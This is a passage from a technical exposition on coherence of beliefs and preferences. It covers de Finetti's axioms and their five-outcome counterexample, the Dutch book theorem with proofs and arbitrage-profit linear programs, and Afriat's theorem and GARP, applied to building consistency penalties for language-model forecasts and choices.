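Chambers and colleagues also show that several axioms can rule out more together than separately, but only when some of them include claims that finite data can't refute. This explains the result for Allais's lotteries. Independence alone allows the two choices if the agent has no view about the unoffered lottery G. Completeness alone also allows them. Together with the other axioms, independence and completeness require the agent to have some view about G, and every possible view leads to a contradiction.

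### Five candidates and no probability measure

An obvious response is to drop the structural axioms and keep only properties that every probability measure has. De Finetti proposed such a list for the relation "at least as likely as" between events. van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, give it as follows, for events made up of finitely many outcomes:

1. The certain event is more likely than the impossible one.
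2. Every event is at least as likely as the impossible one.
3. Any two events are comparable.
4. The relation is transitive.
5. Adding the same outcomes to two events, neither of which contained any of them, doesn't change which is more likely.

De Finetti conjectured that any relation with these properties agrees with some probability measure, meaning that the relation ranks one event as at least as likely as another exactly when its probability is at least as high. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with a five-outcome counterexample.

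Suppose exactly one of Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve will win an election, and a model compares groups of candidates by how likely each group is to include the winner. Its answers include these four:

| Less likely to include the winner | More likely to include the winner |
|---|---|
| Cal | Ann, Ben |
| Ben, Dee | Ann, Cal |
| Ann, Eve | Ben, Cal |
| Ann, Ben, Cal | Dee, Eve |

Write a, b, c, d and e for the candidates' probabilities. Any probability measure that agreed with the answers would have to satisfy four inequalities:

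- c < a + b
- b + d < a + c
- a + e < b + c
- a + b + c < d + e

The left sides add up to 2a + 2b + 2c + d + e, and so do the right sides. The four inequalities together therefore imply that this sum is smaller than itself, which is impossible.

The model could give these four answers and still satisfy de Finetti's axioms on all 32 groups, counting the empty one. To construct such a ranking, we give Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve weights of 1, 5, 6, 2 and 10, and rank the groups by total weight. The two groups in each row of the table then tie, at 6, 7, 11 and 12. Five other ties result from adding the same candidates to both sides of one of these. For example, adding Dee to the first tie makes the group of Cal and Dee tie with the group of Ann, Ben and Dee. Breaking all nine ties in the direction the table requires produces a ranking that matches the four answers and satisfies the axioms.

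The ranking is complete and puts the empty group at the bottom. No three groups have the same weight, so breaking ties can't create a cycle. Adding a candidate to two groups raises both weights equally and doesn't change how ties are broken, so the fifth axiom holds too. A penalty based on de Finetti's list would therefore be zero for these answers, although no probability measure agrees with them.

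Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing conditions, which Dana Scott later stated more simply. His version applies to any list of comparisons in which each event on the left is at most as likely as the event beside it on the right. If every outcome appears equally often on the two sides, every comparison must be a tie. In the table, Ann, Ben and Cal each appear twice on each side, and Dee and Eve each appear once on each side, so Scott's condition requires four ties, but the model gave four strict answers. This is the same kind of failure as in Allais's example, where the differences between chosen and rejected lotteries also cancelled out.

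Scott's condition covers lists of every length, and Suppes explains that no fixed, finite list of simple axioms about all events could replace it. Even for a given number of outcomes, it is hard to determine how many comparisons such a check must combine. Fishburn made a conjecture about this number, but Conder and Slinko gave a counterexample in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*.

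Suppes considered the condition impractical as a theory of belief. Ten outcomes produce 1,024 events and more than half a million pairs to compare, and he called the numbers "out of hand" at 30 or more outcomes. Andrews suggests that having so many possible tests may be an advantage with language models, because it costs little to ask them large numbers of synthetic questions. Thirty outcomes would still produce over a billion events, so nobody could collect a full ranking. But a designer can use a linear program to search for a probability measure that agrees with whatever comparisons are available. Asking for probabilities instead of comparisons also helps, because with ten outcomes, 1,024 stated probabilities settle all of the more than half a million comparisons.

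## How does avoiding sure loss guarantee a probability measure?

Scott's condition for ranked events covers lists of every length. When an agent states numerical probabilities instead of comparisons, the only condition needed is that no bettor can make a sure profit at those numbers. De Finetti proved that this condition holds if and only if some probability measure agrees with every number the agent stated.

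### The theorem

Suppose an agent states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n events, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. A stake of bᵢ on event i costs the bettor bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens, so the bettor's profit is bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if it happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it doesn't. If bᵢ is negative, the bettor sells the ticket to the agent.

A possible world specifies which events happen, so we can write it as a list of 0s and 1s. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are running for one seat against other candidates, and the events are that Ann wins, that Ben wins and that Cal wins. There are eight lists of three 0s and 1s, but only four are possible worlds because at most one of the three can win: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). A Dutch book is a set of stakes that earns the bettor a net profit in every possible world. The theorem is that no Dutch book exists if and only if some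 probability measure over the possible worlds gives each event its stated probability.

A Dutch book must give the bettor a positive profit in every world. If the agent gives Cal a probability of 0, the bettor can get a ticket on Cal for nothing, but this is not a Dutch book because the ticket is worthless if Cal loses. The theorem therefore allows an agent to give probability 0 to something that could happen.

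Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, finds proofs of both directions in a 1931 paper by de Finetti. Andrews cites de Finetti's later treatment in *La prévision* (1937). The theorem requires a finite number of events, but the underlying possibilities can be infinite. For example, tomorrow's return on a stock could be any of infinitely many numbers, but n yes-or-no questions about it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ worlds.

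### Proof of both directions

For the forward direction, suppose a probability measure gives every event its stated probability. Then each ticket costs its expected payout, so any set of bets has an expected profit of zero. A profit that was positive in every world would have a positive expected value, so there is no Dutch book.

For the reverse direction, we suppose that no probability measure fits and construct a Dutch book.

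1. A measure assigns a weight to each world, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. The coherent lists of probabilities are therefore the weighted averages of the worlds. Together they form the convex hull of the worlds, which we can call C.
2. The stated list p lies outside C. Since C is closed and bounded, it contains a point q that is nearest to p in ordinary straight-line distance.
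3. Let the stakes be b = q − p. The bettor buys tickets on events whose probabilities would have to rise to reach q, and sells tickets on those whose probabilities would have to fall.
4. Take any world w. The straight line from q to w stays inside C. A fraction t of the way along it, the squared distance to p is |q − p|² + 2t b·(w − q) + t²|w − q|², where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. If b·(w − q) were negative, a small enough t would give a point of C nearer to p than q is, which is impossible. So b·(w − q) is at least zero.
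5. The bettor's profit in world w is b·(w − p) = b·(w − q) + b·(q − p). The first part is at least zero and the second is |q − p|², which is positive. The bettor therefore profits in every world.

Geometrically, the hyperplane through q at right angles to b (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates p from all the worlds. The stakes are the coefficients in its equation. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) credits de Finetti with the insight that coherence is about separating hyperplanes, and applies it to estimates of any real-valued quantity as well as to probabilities of events.

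In the earlier example of 0.5 each for Ann, Ben and Cal, the nearest coherent point is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Each stake is therefore ⅓ − ½ = −⅙, so the bettor sells a sixth of a ticket on each candidate and collects 3 × ⅙ × $0.50 = $0.25. The bettor pays out a sixth of a dollar if one of the three wins, for a profit of 1/12 of a dollar, and keeps the full $0.25 if none of them does. The separating plane contains the points whose coordinates sum to 1.

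De Finetti's definition of coherence doesn't assume that the probabilities of incompatible events add up. Mundici stresses that this rule, usually an axiom of probability theory, follows from the definition. If an agent's probability for "Ann or Ben" differs from the sum of the separate probabilities, a bettor can make a sure profit by buying whichever is cheaper, the combined bet or the two separate bets, and selling the other.

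The theorem guarantees at least one measure, and there are often many. Suppose the agent gives Ann 0.5, Ben 0.3 and Cal 0.1, and is then asked about Dee, another candidate for the seat. Any answer from 0 to 0.1 is coherent with the first three. Mundici proves that if the earlier answers are coherent, the coherent answers to a further question always form an interval, possibly a single point.

### Either a measure or a Dutch book

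Mundici's own proof uses a result in linear algebra called Gordan's theorem. Make a table with a row for each world and a column for each event. Each entry is the agent's profit in that world from a $1 ticket on that event. Gordan's theorem is that exactly one of two things exists:

- stakes on the columns that make the total of every row negative, or
- weights on the rows, none negative and not all zero, that make the total of every column zero.

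The stakes are a Dutch book. Once scaled to sum to 1, the weights are a probability measure that fits the agent's answers, because a column total of zero means that the event's stated price equals its average payout under these weights.

An agent accused of incoherence can refute the charge by producing a probability measure, and a critic can prove it by producing stakes that guarantee a loss. The same either-or structure appears in finance. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats de Finetti's theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing as one theorem, interpreted first as a statement about beliefs and then as one about prices. Fishburn's condition for lotteries also has this structure, and there a weighted average of zero proves a violation.

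This gives a general way to build a penalty. The designer searches for an object that proves a violation and sets the penalty to the value of the best one. If the search covers every possible proof, a penalty of zero means there is no violation, and the reverse direction of the theorem then supplies an objective.

A Dutch-book penalty that distinguishes small mistakes from large ones requires a cap on the bets. A bettor who doubles every stake doubles the profit, so without a cap the possible profit against any incoherent agent is unlimited. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests whether language models can do Bayesian inference, therefore uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test.

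### Computing the arbitrage profit

The arbitrage profit caps the total stake at 1, counting tickets bought and tickets sold alike. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 otherwise. The linear program is to choose stakes b₁, …, bₙ and a number v so as to

- maximize v, subject to
- Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ v for every world j, and
- Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The largest possible v is the profit the bettor can guarantee. It is never negative, since the bettor can always decline to bet. A programmer can make the absolute values linear by writing each stake as an amount bought minus an amount sold.

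We can now prove the earlier result that this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, measured by the largest change to any one answer. We first show that the profit can't exceed this distance. Take any stakes that obey the cap and any probability measure, and let qᵢ be the probability that the measure gives event i. The guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit under that measure, which is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). Because the stakes total at most 1, this sum can't exceed the largest of the changes |qᵢ − pᵢ|. So no bettor can guarantee more than the distance to any coherent list, including the nearest one.

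The other half is that some bettor can guarantee that much. Andrews and Sarkar and Dragonevskiy both derive it from the minimax theorem:

1. For fixed stakes, the profit in the worst world equals the lowest average profit under any measure, since a measure can put all its weight on that world. The arbitrage profit is therefore the maximum over stakes of the minimum over measures of Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).
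2. This sum is linear in the stakes when we fix the measure, and linear in the measure when we fix the stakes. Both sets of options are convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions the minimax theorem allows us to swap the maximum and the minimum without changing the value.
3. After the swap, the bettor chooses stakes with the measure already fixed. The best choice is to put the whole stake on the event with the largest change, buying if qᵢ is above pᵢ and selling if it is below. This earns the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|.
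4. What remains is the minimum over measures of the largest change, which is the distance to the nearest coherent list.

One practical benefit is that comparing a bettor's stakes with a coherent list can show that both are optimal. If the stakes guarantee a profit of 0.1 and the list is within 0.1 of every answer, no stakes can guarantee a larger profit and no coherent list can be closer to the answers.

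Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. The bettor sells the agent half of a $1 ticket on each, collects $0.60 and pays out $0.50 whatever the weather, for a profit of $0.10. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 makes them coherent and moves each by 0.1, the same amount as the bettor's profit in dollars.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model that forecast the next day's return on a stock. They measured the return in units of its recent standard deviation and asked about ranges of values:

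| Range of the return | Stated probability | Bettor's stake | Nearest coherent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy ⅓ | 0.4111 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy ⅓ | 0.3944 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell ⅓ | 0.8056 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should sum to 0.8167, but they sum to 0.7833. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one of the narrow ranges and pays a third of a dollar on the wide one. Otherwise, no ticket pays out. The payouts cancel either way, so the bettor keeps a third of the difference in price, which is (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.01113. The last column shows coherent probabilities that differ from the stated ones by the same amount, up to rounding.

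The distance result also shows that rounding can't explain this profit. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding moves each answer by at most 0.00005. If the answers were coherent before rounding, rounding could create an arbitrage profit of at most 0.00005, which is less than 1/200 of the profit here.

### Earlier measures and other caps

The idea of dividing a sure loss by the size of the bets is older than language models. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divided it by the amount that either side would have to set aside to cover its possible losses. Their later paper, *Measures of incoherence* (2002), adds the size of the stakes as a third option, and allows the bettor to combine the bets by taking their sum or their maximum. The choice affects the answer even in the rain example, where the best bet is to sell equal numbers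 of tickets on rain and no rain:

| What we divide the sure profit by | Result for 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|
| The total stake | 0.1 |
| The largest single stake | 0.2 |
| The most the agent could lose on each bet, added up | 0.17 |
| The most the bettor could lose on each bet, added up | 0.25 |

Dividing the sure loss by the total stake suits anyone who wants a smooth penalty. Suppose an agent gives an impossible event a probability of 0.01. The bettor sells the agent a $1 ticket on the event for one cent and is certain to keep the cent. That cent is also the most the agent can lose, so dividing by the agent's possible loss gives 1. The result is still 1 for a stated probability of 0.0001, but drops to 0 for a stated probability of 0. Schervish and colleagues use a similar example to show that measures based on possible losses can jump in this way. Dividing by the total stake gives 0.01 and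 0.0001, so the penalty shrinks towards zero with the mistake.

Computer scientists had meanwhile been measuring inconsistency in databases of probabilities by the smallest change needed to make them coherent. In *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, De Bona and Finger (2014) show that the philosophers' bets and the computer scientists' distances are often two forms of the same linear program. They prove that the sure loss with a total stake of 1 equals the largest change needed for coherence, and credit Robert Nau with similar earlier results. They also prove that if the stake on each event is instead capped at 1, the sure loss equals the smallest possible sum of the changes.

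The two caps treat multiple mistakes differently. Suppose the agent who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain also gives 0.55 to a train strike and 0.55 to no strike. The arbitrage profit stays at 0.1, because the bettor earns most per unit of stake by betting only on the weather. With a cap of 1 per event, the bettor sells a full ticket on all four events, collects $2.30 and pays out $2. The profit of 0.3 equals the total change needed to lower all four forecasts to 0.5, which is two changes of 0.1 and two of 0.05. A penalty based on arbitrage profit therefore does not fall when the agent corrects the strike forecasts while the weather forecasts remain worse, but a penalty based on the sum does.

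Some caps on stakes break the equivalence between coherence and avoiding sure loss. The philosopher Julia Staffel proposed a measure of incoherence in which the bettor must buy one whole ticket, sell one whole ticket or abstain on each event. De Bona and Finger prove that under this rule some incoherent agents are safe from every Dutch book. For example, suppose a committee will appoint either exactly two of Ann, Ben and Cal, or nobody. An agent gives each of the three a 0.5 chance of appointment and gives 0.74 to the event that the committee appoints anyone. Coherence requires the first three probabilities to sum to twice the fourth, because every appointment involves two people. They sum to 1.5, but twice the fourth is 1.48.

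To exploit this, the bettor sells one ticket on each person and buys two on the fourth event, for a sure profit of $0.02. None of the 81 combinations of single tickets guarantees a profit, so Staffel's original measure is zero. De Bona and Finger fix this by allowing fractions of a ticket. The arbitrage profit, which already allows fractions, is 0.02/5 = 0.004.

De Bona and Finger's results also cover conditional probabilities, which three of the checks by Paleka and colleagues use. A bet on Q given P is refunded if P doesn't happen. Suppose an agent gives P a probability of 0.1 and "P and Q" a probability of 0.02, but gives Q a probability of 0.6 given P. The first two answers imply 0.2 for the third, so it is 0.4 too high. A bettor can buy one ticket on "P and Q" and sell one on Q given P and 0.6 of a ticket on P. This earns $0.04 whatever happens, on a total stake of 2.6, or about 0.015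 per unit. The profit is small because P is unlikely, so a designer who cares about forecasts conditional on rare events may want to weight those forecasts more heavily.

### How hard is it to check coherence?

The time to solve the linear program is polynomial in the number of worlds, but that number can double with every new event. Andrews and Sarkar keep the number of worlds small by dividing each day's return into four ranges, which gives 4 worlds for a one-day forecast and 256 for a four-day forecast.

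Designers have less control when the events come as logical formulas, such as "the bill passes or the minister resigns". Nils Nilsson had proposed the problem of deciding whether probabilities for such formulas fit any measure. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) studied this problem, which is NP-complete, in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*.

Checking coherence is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem in logic, which is to determine whether a list of formulas can all be true together. Assigning every formula a probability of 1 is coherent if and only if some world makes all the formulas true. So a fast method for checking coherence would also be a fast method for satisfiability.

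When stated probabilities are coherent, there is always a short proof that they are. If any measure fits n stated probabilities, then some measure that gives positive weight to at most n + 1 worlds also fits them. The n probabilities and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 form n + 1 linear equations, and such a system never needs more than n + 1 positive weights. For twenty unrelated events, 21 worlds out of more than a million are enough, and anyone who receives the list can check it by addition. A Dutch book is also short to write down, but checking that it produces a loss in every world may take a long search.

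Programs often use column generation to avoid listing every world. The program solves the problem for a few worlds, then searches for another world in which the resulting stakes earn less than in the worst of the worlds already included. If it finds one, it adds that world and solves the problem again. When no such world exists, the answer is exact. The search can still be slow in the worst case, but De Bona and Finger cite programs that handle thousands of probabilities.

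Stopping early can leave out worlds and so make coherent answers look incoherent, whereas leaving out events can hide real incoherence. Suppose a program omits the world in which Ann, Ben and Cal all lose to someone else. If the agent gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the program will buy a third of a ticket on each for a total of $0.30, calculate a guaranteed payout of a third of a dollar, and report an arbitrage profit of about $0.033, even though the agent's answers are coherent.

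## How do consistent purchases guarantee a utility function?

De Finetti's theorem is about beliefs. To test whether an agent's goals are consistent, economists look at what the agent buys as prices change. Afriat's theorem uses the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) as the condition for consistent purchases, and its proof shows how to construct the utility function.

### What a purchase reveals

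Suppose a consumer makes T shopping trips. On trip t the prices are pₜ and the consumer buys the bundle xₜ, a list of amounts of each good. We write pₜ·xₛ for what the bundle xₛ would have cost on trip t. Every price is positive. The consumer spends the whole budget on each trip, so the budget for trip t is pₜ·xₜ.

Trip t reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, because the consumer could have afforded xₛ but bought xₜ. The revealed preference is strict if xₛ would have cost less than xₜ. If more is better, xₜ must then be better than xₛ, because the consumer could have bought xₛ and spent the change on a little more of every good.

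Revealed preferences also form chains. If one trip reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂ and another for x₂ over x₃, a consumer with a utility function must like x₁ at least as much as x₃. If a chain leads back to its starting point, GARP requires that none of its steps be strict. GARP allows cycles without strict steps because the consumer may be indifferent between the options. For example, someone who buys four coffees one week and four teas the next, when both cost $1, satisfies GARP.

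Afriat circulated the theorem as a discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), three years before publishing it in a journal. Afriat called the axiom "cyclical consistency". Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, credit the name GARP to Hal Varian's 1982 work.

### The theorem

For a finite list of purchases, the following three conditions are equivalent:

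1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u₁, …, u_T and positive numbers λ₁, …, λ_T such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of trips s and t.
3. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the purchases.

"Strictly increasing" means that more of any good, with no less of the others, raises utility. "Concave" means that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture.

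The inequalities in condition 2 are the Afriat inequalities. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2019) explains that Varian interprets uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and λₜ as the utility an extra dollar would have added on that trip. Since pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is the extra cost of xₛ at trip t's prices, the inequality means that the utility gain from xₜ to xₛ can't exceed the value of that extra money.

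Condition 3 has to exclude constant utility functions because they fit any purchases (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

### From a utility function to GARP

For the forward direction, suppose a strictly increasing utility function U rationalizes the purchases. If trip t reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ, then xₛ was affordable, so U(xₜ) ≥ U(xₛ). If the preference is strict, the consumer could also have afforded xₛ with a little more of every good. That larger bundle has more utility than xₛ and no more than xₜ, so U(xₜ) > U(xₛ). If a cycle had a strict step, some bundle would have more utility than itself, so no such cycle exists.

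This argument assumes that the consumer can buy goods in small amounts. Dziewulski and colleagues show what can happen if goods come only in whole units. Suppose a consumer with $3 buys one coffee when coffee costs $3 and milk costs $2, and one milk when the prices are reversed. Each purchase reveals a strict preference for the more expensive good, so GARP fails. But the consumer could never afford more than one item, so someone who cares only about the number of items could have made both purchases.

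The leftover dollar was useless to this consumer. If it could buy some other good that comes in any amount, the consumer would do better to take the cheaper item and spend the change, and GARP would hold again. A designer who asks a language model to buy whole items should therefore make unspent money worth something, or a penalty based on GARP may punish choices that a utility function can explain.

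### From the Afriat numbers to a utility function

The reverse direction has two parts: finding numbers that satisfy the Afriat inequalities, and turning them into a utility function. The second part is easier, so suppose we already have the numbers. Each trip then defines a linear function of the bundle x,

fₜ(x) = uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Let U(x) be the smallest of these T values. The graph of U is the lower envelope of the graphs of the linear functions. Because prices and multipliers are positive, every fₜ is strictly increasing, and the smallest of finitely many increasing linear functions is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. To show that U rationalizes the purchases:

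1. The function fₜ equals uₜ at xₜ. By the Afriat inequalities, every other function is at least uₜ there. So U(xₜ) = uₜ.
2. Let y be any bundle that was affordable on trip t. Then pₜ·(y − xₜ) is at most zero, so fₜ(y) is at most uₜ. Since U(y) is at most fₜ(y), it is at most U(xₜ).

No affordable bundle is therefore better than the one the consumer bought.

For example, suppose coffee costs $2 and milk costs $1, and the consumer buys 2 units of coffee and 4 of milk, which we write as (2, 4). On the next trip coffee costs $1 and milk costs $2, and the consumer buys (4, 2). Each bundle costs $8 on the trip when the consumer buys it and would have cost $10 on the other trip. Neither trip reveals a preference between them, so GARP holds.

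Setting both utility numbers to 0 and both multipliers to 1 satisfies the Afriat inequalities, which become 0 ≤ 2 in both directions. For a units of coffee and b units of milk, the utility function is

U(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b − 8 and a + 2b − 8.

At (2, 4) the two expressions are 0 and 2, and at (4, 2) they are 2 and 0, so both bundles have a utility of 0. Every affordable bundle satisfies 2a + b ≤ 8 on the first trip, which makes the first expression at most 0, and a + 2b ≤ 8 on the second, which makes the second expression at most 0. So no affordable bundle on either trip has a utility above 0.

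Other bundles can tie with the purchase. On the first trip, 8 units of milk and no coffee also have a utility of 0. But the utility function ab makes each of the two purchases the only best choice on its trip. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that a utility function without ties exists whenever the purchases satisfy a stricter axiom, SARP, which forbids all cycles between different bundles, even those without a strict step.

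Now suppose the consumer swaps the two purchases, buying (4, 2) when coffee costs $2 and (2, 4) when milk costs $2. Each purchase costs $10, and the other bundle would have cost $8. The two purchases now reveal opposite strict preferences, so GARP fails. The Afriat inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible because the multipliers are positive.

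*Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) adds the inequalities in the same way for cycles of any length. The utility numbers cancel, so the sum of the cost differences, each multiplied by its multiplier, must be at least zero. Around a cycle that violates GARP, no cost difference is positive and at least one is negative, so the inequalities have no solution.

### Finding the numbers

The remaining step is to show that the Afriat inequalities have a solution whenever GARP holds. Dziewulski and colleagues build one from the top down. They place one bundle above another if a chain of revealed preferences leads from the first to the second but no chain leads back. The top level contains the bundles with nothing above them. The next level contains the bundles with nothing above them once the top level is removed, and so on.

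The construction works because the levels have two properties. First, any bundle on a higher level than the one bought on a trip would have cost more than that trip's budget. If it had fit the budget, the trip would have revealed a preference for the purchase over it, so it would be on the same level as the purchase or a lower one. Second, no trip reveals a strict preference between bundles on the same level. If one did, GARP would rule out any chain of revealed preferences from the less preferred bundle back to the other, so the less preferred bundle would be on a lower level.

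The numbers then follow level by level:

1. Give the top level a utility of 0 and a multiplier of 1.
2. Give all the bundles on the next level the same utility, low enough to satisfy the inequality from every trip on a higher level.
3. Raise the multiplier for each trip on this level until the inequalities for all the higher bundles hold. A large enough multiplier always exists because those bundles cost more than the budget.
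4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each lower level.

An example from Polisson and Renou has three purchases:

| Trip | Prices of coffee and milk | Purchase | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (2, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 and $2 | (4, 1) | $6 | $6 | $4 |
| 2 | $2 and $2 | (2, 2) | $10 | $8 | $6 |
| 3 | $2 and $1 | (2, 1) | $9 | $6 | $5 |

Trip 1 reveals a preference for (4, 1) over both other bundles. Trip 2 reveals a preference for (2, 2) over (2, 1). Trip 3 reveals no preference among the three bundles. The levels from top to bottom are therefore (4, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 1).

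We set u₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1 for the top bundle. For the second bundle, trip 1 requires u₂ ≤ 0 + (6 − 6), so we set u₂ = 0, and λ₂ = 1 is large enough. For the third, trip 1 requires u₃ ≤ 0 + (4 − 6) and trip 2 requires u₃ ≤ 0 + (6 − 8), so we set u₃ = −2. λ₃ must satisfy 0 ≤ −2 + 4λ₃ and 0 ≤ −2 + λ₃, so we set λ₃ = 2. The utility of (a, b) is then the smallest of a + 2b − 6, 2a + 2b − 8 and 4a + 2b − 12.

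Polisson and Renou use a different method and get utilities of ¾, ½ and 0, with multipliers of ⅛, ¼ and ½. Their utilities rank (4, 1) strictly above (2, 2), while the solution above ranks them equally. Both solutions fit the purchases because the two bundles cost the same on trip 1, so choosing (4, 1) shows only that it is at least as good as (2, 2).

None of this takes much computation. A program doesn't need to look at each possible cycle separately, of which ten purchases have 1,112,073 by a formula in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026). It can make a table of the preferences that each purchase directly reveals, then fill in the indirect preferences by trying each purchase in turn as a link between two others. This takes about a thousand steps for ten purchases. GARP holds if no entry in the completed table conflicts with a strict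 preference in the other direction. *Afriat's Theorem and Negative Cycles* shows that once a program has ruled out cycles, a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the Afriat numbers in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of purchases. The GARP check gives only a yes or no, so a penalty also needs a measure of how badly the purchases fail, such as the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) or a money-pump index.

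### Why pairs are not enough

It would be simpler to check only whether any two purchases contradict each other. With three goods this can miss a violation. Suppose a consumer buys one item on each of three trips:

| Trip | Price of coffee | Price of milk | Price of tea | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | One coffee |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | One milk |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | One tea |

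Each purchase costs $2. On trip 1 the consumer could have afforded a milk but not a tea, so the trip reveals a strict preference for coffee over milk and nothing about tea. Similarly, trip 2 reveals a strict preference for milk over tea, and trip 3 for tea over coffee. No two trips conflict, because only one trip reveals anything about each pair of drinks. But the three preferences form a cycle, and no strictly increasing utility function fits them.

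With only two goods, pairwise checks are enough. *Transitivity of preferences* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock) traces the first formal statement of this result to Hugh Rose in 1958. Rose's version relates SARP to its pairwise counterpart. Banerjee and Murphy (2006) gave the version for GARP in *A simplified test for preference rationality of two-commodity choice*, turned it into a test and applied it to experimental choices.

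Cherchye and colleagues also find the exact condition under which pairwise checks are enough for any number of goods. It uses each trip's prices divided by that trip's budget, so that every purchase costs 1. For any three trips, some weighted average of two of these price lists must be at least as high as the third for every good, or no higher than it for every good.

To see why this helps, suppose a cycle leads from x₁ to x₂ to x₃ and back to x₁, and an average of p₂ and p₃ is at least as high as p₁ for every good. The bundle x₃ costs 1 at p₃ and at most 1 at p₂, so it costs at most 1 at that average, and hence at p₁. Trip 1 then reveals a preference for x₁ over x₃, while trip 3 reveals the opposite, so these two trips already conflict. A similar argument covers the other cases.

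Any three price lists for two goods meet the condition, which gives Rose's result. The prices in the table above fail it because tea costs $3 on trip 1, more than any average of its prices on the other two trips ($1 and $2), while milk costs $1, less than any average of its prices on those trips ($2 and $3). The other two trips fail in the same way. The condition involves only prices and budgets, so a designer can check it before asking a model anything. Cherchye and colleagues prove the condition for SARP and extend it to GARP for consumers who buy some of every good.

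Checking slightly longer cycles isn't enough in general. In 1953 Samuelson asked whether ruling out cycles up to some fixed length would be enough. Wayne Shafer showed in 1977 that no fixed length is enough for three goods, according to Peters and Wakker (1996), who extended the result to any larger number of goods in *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities*. For a record of T purchases, checking cycles of up to T steps is always enough, but this limit grows with the record.

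Pairwise consistency has its own representation theorem. Aguiar and colleagues prove that purchases pass the pairwise version of GARP if and only if they fit a certain kind of preference function, which assigns a number to each pair of bundles, showing which is better, rather than a utility to each bundle. The preferences it represents can contain cycles, like those that majority voting can produce. If three people rank the drinks coffee–milk–tea, milk–tea–coffee and tea–coffee–milk, a majority prefers coffee to milk, milk to tea, and tea to coffee. A penalty based on pairwise checks therefore measures departures from a well-defined class of objectives, but that class is wider than the class of utility functions. It may also describe people better, since Aguiar and colleagues report that researchers routinely find violations of GARP in people's choices, but not of the pairwise version.

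### What purchases cannot refute

The forward proof only has to assume that every bundle has a better one nearby, which economists call local nonsatiation. The utility function doesn't have to be strictly increasing. Yet if GARP holds, the theorem provides a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls this a remarkable feature of the theorem. So no finite list of purchases can refute any of these three properties without refuting utility maximization altogether.

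Concavity is the most surprising of the three. Suppose a consumer's utility is a² + b², where a and b are again the amounts of coffee and milk. This consumer dislikes mixing the two and always spends the whole budget on the cheaper one, or on either one if the prices are equal. Someone with the concave utility a + b could make all the same purchases, because they also buy only the cheaper one when prices differ and don't mind which mixture they buy when prices are equal. Polisson and Renou quote Samuelson's remark that the parts of a consumer's preferences that differ here are "shrouded in eternal darkness", because nobody buying at fixed prices ever chooses a bundle there.

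Polisson and Renou explain this by the freedom to choose the gaps between utility numbers. A concave function requires the gain from a better bundle to be small enough relative to the gain from a cheaper, worse one. With finitely many bundles, we can always make the gaps shrink fast enough towards the top without changing the order. Expected utility doesn't allow this, because choices between lotteries depend on the size of the gaps as well as the order. Choices under risk can therefore refute concavity, as can purchases made with quantity discounts or other pricing that curves the edge of the budget set.

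Requiring a smooth utility function is also stronger than requiring GARP. Suppose a consumer buys 4 units each of coffee and milk when their prices are equal, and again when coffee costs twice as much as milk. These purchases satisfy GARP, but if the utility function were smooth, an extra unit of coffee at (4, 4) would have to be worth both one and two extra units of milk. Any utility function that fits these purchases must therefore have a kink at that point.

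### Choices other than purchases

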